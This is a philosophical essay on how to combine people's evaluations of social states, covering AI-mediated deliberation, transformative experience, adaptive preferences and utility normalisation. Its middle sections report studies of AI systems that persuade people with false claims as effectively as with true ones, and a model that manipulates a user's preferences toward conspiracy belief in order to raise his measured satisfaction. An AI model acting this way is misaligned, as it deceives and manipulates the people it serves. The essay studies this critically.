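Bringing people together for a weekend of discussion, as in Dallas, is expensive, which is one reason for the interest in using AI to run discussions. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how far each member would endorse each draft. The system selects the draft with the best predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

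*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 United Kingdom residents and notes that the revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This modest advantage concerns how well the statements were drafted, and a person can prefer one wording of a compromise without changing her view of the issue.

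*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) makes a similar point about the "common ground" that the system looks for, which consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Ben might accept "Y has real advantages" as a group statement and still give Y the same score. An organiser who treated the group's statement as evidence of each member's reflective view would be mistaking a compromise for a change of mind.

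*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the choices of target, training data and aggregation method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. This criticism seems right. It also applies to human moderators, although a single AI system could repeat the same choice in thousands of groups.

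*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because an AI mediator doesn't reduce the work of reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. This could include people who would never give up a weekend to deliberate, but the people represented don't reflect on anything themselves. If Ben's representative changes its position, that is a prediction about Ben, and the organisers still have to ask him whether it is right.

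### Persuasion without reflection

An AI system that can lead a discussion can also argue for one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

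The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters had voted on which positions to argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching against the AI didn't help the debaters significantly. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

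The likely reason is the quantity of information. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were equally strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

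Participants in these experiments said they were better informed afterwards, and many changed their minds. Of those who initially opposed the position and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it. They had heard only one side of the question, from an AI whose false claims were as persuasive as its true ones. Someone who saw only their answers before and after might conclude that they had changed their minds through reflection.

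Effects of this size could change the winner in our example, depending on when the organisers asked. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. They calculated that the AI's immediate effect on this group had been 12.9 points out of 100, or about 1.3 on a ten-point scale. If an AI argued for Z with all five evaluators and raised their scores by that much, Z's mean after the repairs would rise from 5.6 to 6.9 and overtake X's 6.6. By the follow-up survey, the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, which would put Z at about 5.8, below X.

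### Telling reflection from persuasion

There is little evidence that people keep a view they have thought through for longer than one somebody talked them into, so durability may not be a good test of which happened. About 15% of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up. In America in One Room, 16% of the change on foreign policy and 29% of the change on immigration remained after ten months, before any comparison with the control group. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the effects of a weekend of balanced discussion don't seem to have lasted much better than those of a quarter of an hour of one-sided argument.

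Fishkin and colleagues reply that fading is no objection to a deliberative poll. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and people later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of using the poll to advise a government. It is less helpful to an organiser who wants to replace someone's evaluation, because the person may no longer hold the new one by the time anyone acts on it. A change that lasts for months is unlikely to come from a passing mood or a wish to please the researchers, but it may still be unsound, since Chen could hold a false belief for years.

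Another test is to see what happens when the arguments point the other way. Divide a sample at random, and let equally skilled advocates argue for Z with one half and against it with the other. If the average score for Z changes by $\Delta_1$ in the first half and $\Delta_2$ in the second, we can split the result into a shared change $m$ and a push $a$ that depends on which side people heard:

$$m = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}{2}$$

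If the first half goes up by 2 points and the second goes down by 1, then $m$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1.5, so most of the change depends on which side people heard. A score taken after hearing one side is therefore a poor estimate of what the person would say after hearing both. The person may still have reasoned well, since it is sensible to respond to the arguments one has heard. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run this test, because their persuaders all argued for the same side of each issue. They cite experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which AI systems talked people into them, so a change of mind after such a conversation is weak evidence of which view is better supported.

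The organisers should then let everyone hear both sides. They would also have to vary the order, since Chen's score for Y depended on which argument came first.

The most direct test is the person's own later verdict, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment suggests how to ask for it. Suppose an AI advocate has moved Eli's score for Z from 6 to 8. A month later, the organisers could show him both scores, tell him which of the advocate's claims were false, give him the best replies to the others, and ask which score, if either, he stands by, without setting a default. If he goes back to 6 once he learns that the claims were false, the organisers have good reason to use 6. They should ask more than once, because Boerstler and colleagues' results suggest that a single answer to a close question is unreliable.

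Eli's verdict is less helpful if the conversation changed his values as well as his beliefs, because he might then sincerely approve of the change, as Carlsmith's brainwashed man does.

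## When the values themselves change

Some of the instability in people's moral judgements may reflect changes in their values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the kidney experiment, with 404 people. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who used to weigh eight facts and now weighs three may have decided that the other five don't matter, and an average of their old and new answers would represent a view they never held.

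Such a change need not correct a mistake. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), an essay on whether human values are fixed, distinguishes three forms it can take. People may replace one value with another, as when a woman comes to think that animals matter morally and so gives up meat. They may add a value, as when a man who has always prized courage starts to prize compassion too. Or they may refine one, as when someone who took honesty to mean saying nothing false decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann thinks such changes are unavoidable because people keep meeting situations they have never formed a view about.

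Suppose Eli's values would change if X came about. He scores X 1 now but would score it 9 after living in it for some years. He has the facts right both times but cares about different things. With Chen's and Dita's scores repaired, X's mean is 6.6 using Eli's present score and 8.2 using his later one. X comes first either way, but only because both of the other scores were repaired. If the organisers had corrected Chen's belief but missed Dita's fever, X would average 5.4 with Eli's present score, behind Y's 6.6, and 7.0 with his later score, ahead of Y.

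### Choosing for a later self

Philosophers have mostly discussed Eli's problem as one that individuals face in big decisions. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) made it prominent. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that Paul describes two kinds of transformation. An experience can teach you what something is like when you couldn't have known beforehand, as tasting durian for the first time does. It can also change something central to who you are, including your values. Having a child may do both. Decision theory tells you to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but before the child arrives you can't tell how good parenthood would be for you, and your utilities before and after may conflict.

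Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a solution. He had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that he might come to value time with the child above time with his friends. He suggests treating your future utilities as one more thing to be uncertain about, and using other people's experience to estimate how likely each possibility is. He then compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge and uses its own beliefs, but it chooses the option $a$ with the highest weighted sum of all the selves' utilities:

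$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_i^s\, U_i^s(a)$$

Here $s$ is one way things might go if you choose $a$, including how your values would develop, and $P(s \mid a)$ is its probability. $U_i^s$ is the utility function you would have at time $i$ in $s$, and $\alpha_i^s$ is the weight given to the self who has it.

If Eli's present score has weight $\alpha$ and his later score has weight $1-\alpha$, X gets $\alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha) \times 9 = 9 - 8\alpha$. Suppose living in Y would leave his score for Y at 7. X then scores higher than Y for Eli only if $\alpha$ is below one quarter.

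The sum compares X as judged by the Eli who would live in X with Y as judged by the Eli who would live in Y. It doesn't use the later Eli's ranking of the two. Pettigrew defends this with an example. One pill comes with lemon sorbet and makes you love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. Another comes with chocolate ice cream and makes you hate it, though only slightly less than you hate sorbet. Taking the first pill is obviously better, even though you will then wish you had the ice cream.

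For the same reason, being glad afterwards doesn't justify a choice. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she didn't wait, she would love her child and be glad she hadn't waited. But if she waited, she would be just as glad to have the other child, and her values at the time of choosing clearly favour waiting.

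The organisers therefore have to consider how each person would adapt to each state. Ana and the recovered Dita each give Y a 2. If living in Y would raise both scores to 9, Y's mean would rise from 5.0 to 7.8, well above the 6.6 that X has without adaptation. Counting Eli's adaptation to X but not Ana's and Dita's to Y would bias the comparison against Y.

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights. Following Derek Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. The connection can be shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices one self made for another. If shared values are what count, the later Eli would get less weight, because the later and present Elis disagree about X by eight points.

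Pettigrew thinks a person may give weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her. Some philosophers would ignore past selves altogether, and Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. In reply, Pettigrew compares such a past self to a grandmother who put her own interests aside to educate her granddaughter, Roshni, and hoped she would go to university. Nobody would criticise Roshni for letting her late grandmother's hope tip a close decision.

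Critics object to both parts of the solution. Paul argues that someone who chooses a life from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because the choice doesn't come from her own sense of what that life would be like. Randell objects to how Pettigrew measures utility. Suppose the best outcome has utility 10 and the worst 0. If you are indifferent between getting some outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, that outcome gets 7.5. This works only if risk has no value in itself. But mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and Randell thinks some transformative experiences are valuable partly because you risk becoming someone you would now dislike. If so, removing the risk to measure the outcome would change what you are measuring. Pettigrew accepts that people's willingness to take risks is an imperfect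 guide to how much they want something, but thinks it is usually good enough.

The freedom Pettigrew leaves in choosing the weights suits a man deciding whether to adopt a child. It suits organisers less well, because their choice of $\alpha$ for Eli can set X's mean anywhere between 6.6 and 8.2. They could let Eli choose $\alpha$, but then the present Eli would decide how much the later Eli counts. That is hard to defend if evaluations are claims, because the later Eli is the one who would have to live in X.

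### Contentment under deprivation

How much the later score should count depends partly on why it rose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People, too, can stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why. Elster asks why a theory of justice should aim to satisfy wants that a lack of options has shaped. He distinguishes this process from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will usually still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas the fox would change his mind once he could reach the grapes.

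The organisers could imagine offering Eli a move to Y after ten years in X. If his score for X would fall back towards 1 as soon as he had the choice, he gave the 9 out of resignation. If it would stay at 9, he has probably come to value life in X for what it offers.

Amartya Sen gave a statistical example of this worry in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, surveyors near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows in that society were especially deprived. Sen concluded that people who have learned to expect little may not report how badly off they are. The figures don't show whether the widows had low standards for health or thought it improper to complain. In the second case, their values had not changed, and they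 might have answered differently in a more private interview.

Martha Nussbaum describes a clearer change in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She visited severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they were much less content and had begun to demand improvements. Judged by their combined stated satisfaction, the programme would have appeared harmful.

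Nussbaum proposes judging societies partly by whether people have certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in politics, however satisfied they say they are. This protects people who have been taught to expect little. But it also makes part of the evaluation independent of their own views, and someone has to decide which capabilities count as central.

### Patients and the public

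Health economists can measure something like Eli's change by asking people with and without a condition to value it. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance reported that members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56.

The gap affects what a health service should buy. A treatment that gives someone ten more years on dialysis is worth 3.9 years of full health by the public's figure and 5.6 by the patients'. A transplant that replaces ten years on dialysis with ten in full health is worth 6.1 by the public's figure but only 4.4 by the patients'. Using patients' values therefore strengthens the case for treatments that extend life on dialysis and weakens the case for transplants.

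Later studies disagree about how general the gap is. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference between patients and the public. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients gave higher values than the public when researchers used time trade-off or a simple rating scale, but not when they used gambles.

There are several explanations, and they call for different corrections:

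- The public may forecast badly. People asked to imagine dialysis think about the machine and forget that they would still have friends and television. Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods for a week. The two groups' moods hardly differed, though healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. If this explains the gap, the public has made a factual mistake like Chen's, and the patients' figure is better.
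- Patients may use the scale differently. A patient who compares herself with others on the ward may call her health "good" when she would once have called it "poor". Her score has then risen without any change in how she lives or what she values, and the organisers should convert it back.
- Patients may have changed what they value. Someone who can no longer play football may come to care more about his family. Neither his old score nor his new one is then mistaken.

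Adaptation also has limits. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in two large national surveys before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. This is compatible with the dialysis result, because people's moods can differ from their considered satisfaction.

Smith and colleagues (2006) found evidence that fits Elster's test. They compared people who had a colostomy, a surgical opening for the bowel, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did. They may have seen the condition more clearly once they had an alternative, or they may have forgotten how well they had lived with it.

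Disabled people's contentment can still count. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that one could dismiss anybody's satisfaction as adaptation, since people without disabilities have also grown used to their bodies. Nussbaum's example is convincing because malnutrition damages people whether or not they mind it. Anyone who wants to discount a deaf person's high score for her life needs a similar independent argument that deafness is bad for her.

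### Dementia and earlier wishes

In dementia, a change of values and an impairment of judgement may have the same cause. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited regularly. She liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, repeatedly painted the same picture, and read mysteries without following the plot. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if she had signed an instruction, while still well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once demented.

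He thinks they should obey it. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves, but also critical interests in the shape and meaning of their whole lives, and Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests. Only her earlier self could, and respecting her autonomy means respecting what that self decided.

Rebecca Dresser's reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), doubts that most people care as much about the overall story of their lives as Dworkin supposes. People also sign instructions without knowing what dementia would be like for them, and they can't revise them once they find out. If memory and personality have changed enough, it is also unclear why the earlier woman should have authority over the present one. Dresser would treat Margo as long as her life is good for her now.

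Agnieszka Jaworska defends an intermediate position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Many patients in the earlier stages can't plan but still value things, meaning they think some things are right or worth doing and would be ashamed to act otherwise. Jaworska thinks carers should respect those present values. This seems the best of the three answers for patients who still have such values, but it doesn't settle Margo's case if she no longer has any.

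Pettigrew's examples of deathbed conversions illustrate the difference between impairment and change. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion, is dying and terrified, and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, comes to believe in God after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is fatally injured on her way home and also asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and that fear is stopping him from acting on them, while Brenda's values have really changed. Dementia fits neither description well, because it can destroy the old values, as Brenda's conversion did, but it does so through damage that gives the person no reason to abandon them.

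For the organisers, happiness like Margo's bears on only part of an evaluation. Suppose Ana developed dementia and were cheerful in Y, which she had once scored 2. Her cheerfulness would be good evidence about how her own life was going, but if she had scored Y low because it was unjust to other people, her cheerfulness would not be evidence against that judgement.

### Outcomes that shape their own evaluators

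Eli changes because of the state being evaluated. If the organisers always used the scores that people would give after adapting, they would reward states for changing people. Suppose all five evaluators now give a state W a score of 0, but its government would condition everyone to give it 10. W's mean adapted score would be 10, so it would beat X, Y and Z.

Most people would reject W because of how the 10s came about. Ammann argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. One plausible test is how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it. Eli might pass if he came to like X by living there, free to leave, among friends who disagreed with one another, but the citizens of W would fail. Many cases fall in between, such as a person whose tastes drift as a video service keeps recommending more of the same. The test also covers only the process,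 so someone who freely directed his own change and became cruel could still pass.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems that can alter the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a believer. The first such video scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a believer.

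Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that one might give such a system and find a serious weakness in each:

| Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early values |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to better values |
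| The person's at each moment, with no influence on values allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The immediate one alone, ignoring the future | Still rewards tricks such as clickbait |
| Those of one favoured version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Eli's earliest evaluation gives a score of 1, and his latest gives 9. Using the earliest gives a system no credit for changing him, but this rule can still make people unhappy. Derek, another of the paper's examples, wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that used his original evaluation would push him into poetry and keep him there. The last goal in the table allows influence only if every version of the person thinks the result is at least as good as doing nothing. An educational system might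 meet that condition, but no action the system could take for Bob would be better than doing nothing.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives evidence that this danger exists outside examples. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under some baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline could be a human tutor. This would rule out W while still allowing people's values to change, but the measured size of a shift depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Eli's eight-point shift looks enormous if his views would otherwise have stayed the same, and ordinary if most people who emigrate change as much.

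Too little change is also a risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems trained on people's past preferences could keep steering people back to those preferences and so slow the development of a whole society's values. If 18th-century Europeans had owned such systems, the systems might have helped preserve their views on slavery.

New technology could make both risks much greater. Schools, preachers and advertisers can change people's values only to a limited extent, but genetic engineering or brain implants might one day produce people who value almost anything. An AI whose goal was to satisfy human values, whatever they were, could then succeed by changing them. Tying the goal to the values people hold today would prevent that, but it would also bind all later generations to the opinions of people who had never faced the choices such technology creates.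 Averaging people's values over a century would only slow the drift. A compromise would let values change but penalize their distance from today's, and today's people would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

### When to expect reflection to help

Refining a value is easier to defend than replacing one. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under certain assumptions a person should expect to gain from refining their values. Suppose Eli gives Y a 7 without having considered whether local councils or a national government would run it. He expects that on reflection he would give one version 9 and the other 5, but he has no idea which. If he reflects first and can then choose the version, he gets one he rates 9, whereas he can expect an average of 7 from accepting whichever version comes.

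In general, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the scores that he would give the two versions after reflection, and $p$ the probability he would then attach to getting the first if he left the matter open. His present score $U_0$ satisfies

$$U_0 = \mathbb{E}[p u_1 + (1-p) u_2] < \mathbb{E}[\max(u_1, u_2)]$$

The equality is an assumption that London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle. Under this principle, your present score for an option must equal the average of the scores you expect to give it after reflection. The inequality holds because the better of two different things is better than a mixture of them. It requires enough uncertainty about what reflection will reveal that the two versions almost certainly turn out to differ in value. The theorem also assumes that reflection involves no loss, such as of time or effort. If it does, and each further round helps less than the last,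 Eli should continue only while the expected gain is at least as large as the loss.

The gain comes from the choice between versions. If the organisers offer Y only as a whole, reflecting may still clarify Eli's score, but he has no better version to pick.

London and Mohseni say their result concerns making existing commitments more precise, not the changes that transformative experiences bring. The distinction matters for Eli because his adaptation to X violates the reflection principle. Someone who is only refining his values can't predict whether his score for an option will rise or fall, but if the organisers tell Eli what living in X would do to him, he can predict that his score for it will rise by eight points. If he thought the later Eli would just understand his present values better, he ought to raise his score now. If he still gives X a 1, he is rejecting the later Eli's standards,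 and the theorem gives him no reason to adopt them.

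## Putting different people's scores on one scale

Once the organisers have settled on the present Eli's scores, they have to combine them with everybody else's. With the corrections to Chen and Dita, the scores are:

| Evaluator | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Chen | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dita | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Eli | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **33** | **25** | **28** |

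Ben, Chen and Eli all give Y a 7, but they may not mean the same thing. For Chen and Eli it is the highest of their three scores, while for Ben it is 3 points below his score for X. Ben may think all three states are fairly good, or he may be a generous marker who rarely goes below 6. Adding up the columns assumes that a point is worth the same whoever gives it.

The winner depends on that assumption. Suppose each of Eli's points is worth $k$ of anyone else's. The totals for X, Y and Z are then

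$$32 + k, \qquad 18 + 7k, \qquad 22 + 6k$$

X wins if $k$ is below 2, Z wins if it is between 2 and 4, and Y wins if it is above 4. Multiplying Eli's scores by ten, as if he had marked out of 100, gives means of 8.4 for X, 17.6 for Y and 16.4 for Z, so Y wins. Everyone's own ranking, including Eli's, stays the same throughout.

If the scores are evidence, the organisers have a calibration problem, like averaging thermometer readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A correct conversion exists, and they might find it by having everyone score some of the same easy cases. If the scores are claims, the conversion determines how much each person's interests count, so it has to be fair as well.

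### What gambles reveal

The gambles that Pettigrew uses to measure utility show how strongly one person prefers things. Suppose Eli doesn't mind whether he gets Z for certain or a gamble with a 5/6 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of X. Utilities of 1, 7 and 6 for X, Y and Z fit that, but 10, 70 and 60 predict exactly the same choices. So do any others of the form

$$u'(s) = a\,u(s) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

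Eli's choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of his scale, much as physics doesn't determine whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. His choices show that the gap between X and Z is five times the gap between Z and Y for him, but even watching him choose between more gambles wouldn't tell us whether either gap is larger than Ana's gap between X and Y.

### Stretching everyone's range

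The simplest remedy gives each person's worst state 0 and best state 1, and keeps the others in proportion:

$$r_i(s) = \frac{u_i(s) - \min_t u_i(t)}{\max_t u_i(t) - \min_t u_i(t)}$$

Adding up the results is called relative utilitarianism. It gives:

| Evaluator | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dita | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Eli | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
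| **Total** | **3.5** | **2.25** | **2.08** |

X still wins, but Y now ranks above Z, which was 3 points ahead of Y on the raw totals. The change is mostly due to Chen, who prefers Y to Z. Chen's scores run only from 5 to 7, so the formula divides them by 2, while it divides Ana's by 8. One of Chen's points therefore counts as much as four of Ana's.

Range normalisation therefore favours people who express mild preferences. That is reasonable if Chen cares as much as Ana and just avoids the ends of the scale. But if Chen thinks the three states are about equally good, the formula turns a slight preference into a strong one. Someone who scores the states 5, 5.1 and 5 has as much influence as Ana, although someone who is indifferent has none.

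Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for aggregating preferences. They chiefly weakened independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the social ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, has a good example of why one might give up this condition. One person values three options at 1, 0 and $\alpha$, and another values them at 0, 1 and $\alpha$. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. But if $\alpha$ is 0.95, the third option is an excellent compromise, and if it is 0.05, the third option is nearly the worst outcome for both people. Relative utilitarianism picks the third option whenever $\alpha$ is above one half.

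Brandl extends the rule to people who also disagree about the facts by averaging their probabilities and, separately, adding their normalised utilities. This requires a weaker Pareto principle. Suppose a policy leads to outcome A or outcome B. One person wants A and is 90% sure of getting it, and the other wants B and is 90% sure of getting B. Both value the policy at 0.9, while the first values a safe alternative at 0.9 and the second values it at 0.8. Neither would object to the policy, but they accept it for incompatible reasons. On their average probabilities, A and B are equally likely, so the policy is worth only 0.5 to each of them and the safe alternative is much better.

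Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's case for ranking options by a weighted sum of utilities. Society should be indifferent between two options if only two people care which one happens and their preferences are opposed and equally strong on the 0–1 scale. If the strength is $d$ and the two people's weights are $w_j$ and $w_k$, then $w_j d - w_k d = 0$, so the weights are equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the 0–1 scale to measure strength is a moral judgement. It treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't.

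According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether it is fair to treat people as equally well off whenever each has what they most prefer. Under that rule, someone who is happy with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar would count as equally badly off if neither got their favourite meal. A society that helps the worst off would then spend far more on the person who wants caviar.

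### Changing the list

Relative utilitarianism also gives an advantage to anyone who can change the list of options. Suppose Ana, who prefers Z to Y, persuades the organisers to add a state W, which the five evaluators score 5, 7, 0, 4 and 3. Only Chen's range changes, because everyone else's score for W lies between their existing best and worst. Chen's scores now run from 0 to 7, so Chen's preference for Y over Z shrinks from 1 to 2/7. The new totals are 3.86 for X, 2.80 for Z, 2.25 for Y and 1.46 for W, so adding W has moved Z above Y even though W itself comes last.

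Dhillon and Mertens's axioms limit this only slightly. They prevent an added option from having any effect if everybody thinks it is exactly as good as some state or gamble already available. W is not such an option, because no existing state or gamble is as bad for Chen. In this example, X's rank is more secure than Y's or Z's. With scores limited to 0–10, adding states could make Y tie with X but could never put Y or Z above X.

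Other ways of rescaling each person's scores separately have the same weakness. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and avoids a dictator is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying.

### Equal variance

Amartya Sen thought the 0–1 rule was arbitrary, because one could just as well give the worst option 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some rules are better than others at giving everyone an "equal say". They mainly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, but they think the argument bears on people too. They recommend equalising the variance of the scores:

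$$z_i(s) = \frac{u_i(s) - \bar{u}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the mean of person $i$'s scores and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores. In our example the totals are 2.18 for X, −0.88 for Y and −1.31 for Z, which ranks them in the same order as before.

One of their arguments starts from the idea that a person who scores every state the same has no influence. They treat each person's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per state, and measure influence by the distance to the nearest point where all scores are equal. With ordinary distance, equal influence means equal standard deviations. But if distance means the largest difference on any single state, the same argument supports equal ranges.

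Their other argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose Eli gets a little extra weight, and nobody knows yet how the others will score. The chance that the extra weight tips a choice between two states in his favour is proportional to the gap between his scores for them. If it does, his gain equals that gap. His expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of states gives twice the variance. Equalising the variance gives everyone the same expected benefit from a little extra weight.

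The two rules can give very different results when there are many options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is always wrong and almost everything else is fine. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. The absolutist theory gets so much influence because it puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other.

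Equal variance reduces the influence of such a theory, but it favours people with one intense concern that few states raise. Suppose someone gives 0 to a fraction $p$ of the states and 10 to all the others. After normalisation, the gap between the two groups is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 2 if she objects to half the states, but about 10 if she objects to only one in a hundred, so she can come close to vetoing that state. A defender could say this is fair, since she has no influence on the choice among the other ninety-nine.

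If the organisers recalculate the variance for each new list, equal variance can also give cyclical results, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every statistical rule of this kind. They would instead calculate the variance across all the lists that might have come up, weighted by how probable each was. This also allows one choice to matter more to a person than another. But it is much harder, and whoever estimates the probabilities gains some of the power that Ana had when she added W.

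### The utility monster

Normalisation prevents one person with enormous scores from deciding the outcome. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If we simply add up utilities, we should give the monster everything. Eli is a milder example of a utility monster if his points really are worth ten of anyone else's.

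*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a firefighting robot. The robot can save one person it can see, or break into another room where there is a 50% chance of finding four people. Its designers give 99% weight to a utilitarian theory that scores the visible person's room at −2 and the other at −1. They give 1% to a theory of absolute duties, which scores the same rooms at −1,000 and −10,000. The weighted sums are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot saves the visible person, following the theory its designers hardly believe. If each theory's scores ran from 0 to 1, the other room would score 0.99 and the visible person's room 0.01.

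Szabo and colleagues don't think we can normalise the difference away, because the large numbers represent how strong the duties are in that theory. The same objection applies to people's scores. If Eli gives X a 1 because he would be tortured there, and Chen gives Z a 5 because it would be slightly dull, range normalisation records both as 0. Limiting Eli's influence protects the others from a utility monster, but it also leaves out most of what is wrong with torturing him.

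### Shared anchors

Another remedy fixes two points that are supposed to mean the same to everybody. The health surveys described earlier use being dead and being in full health:

$$v_i(s) = \frac{u_i(s) - u_i(\text{dead})}{u_i(\text{full health}) - u_i(\text{dead})}$$

Adding another illness to the survey doesn't move either anchor, so nobody can gain influence by changing the list.

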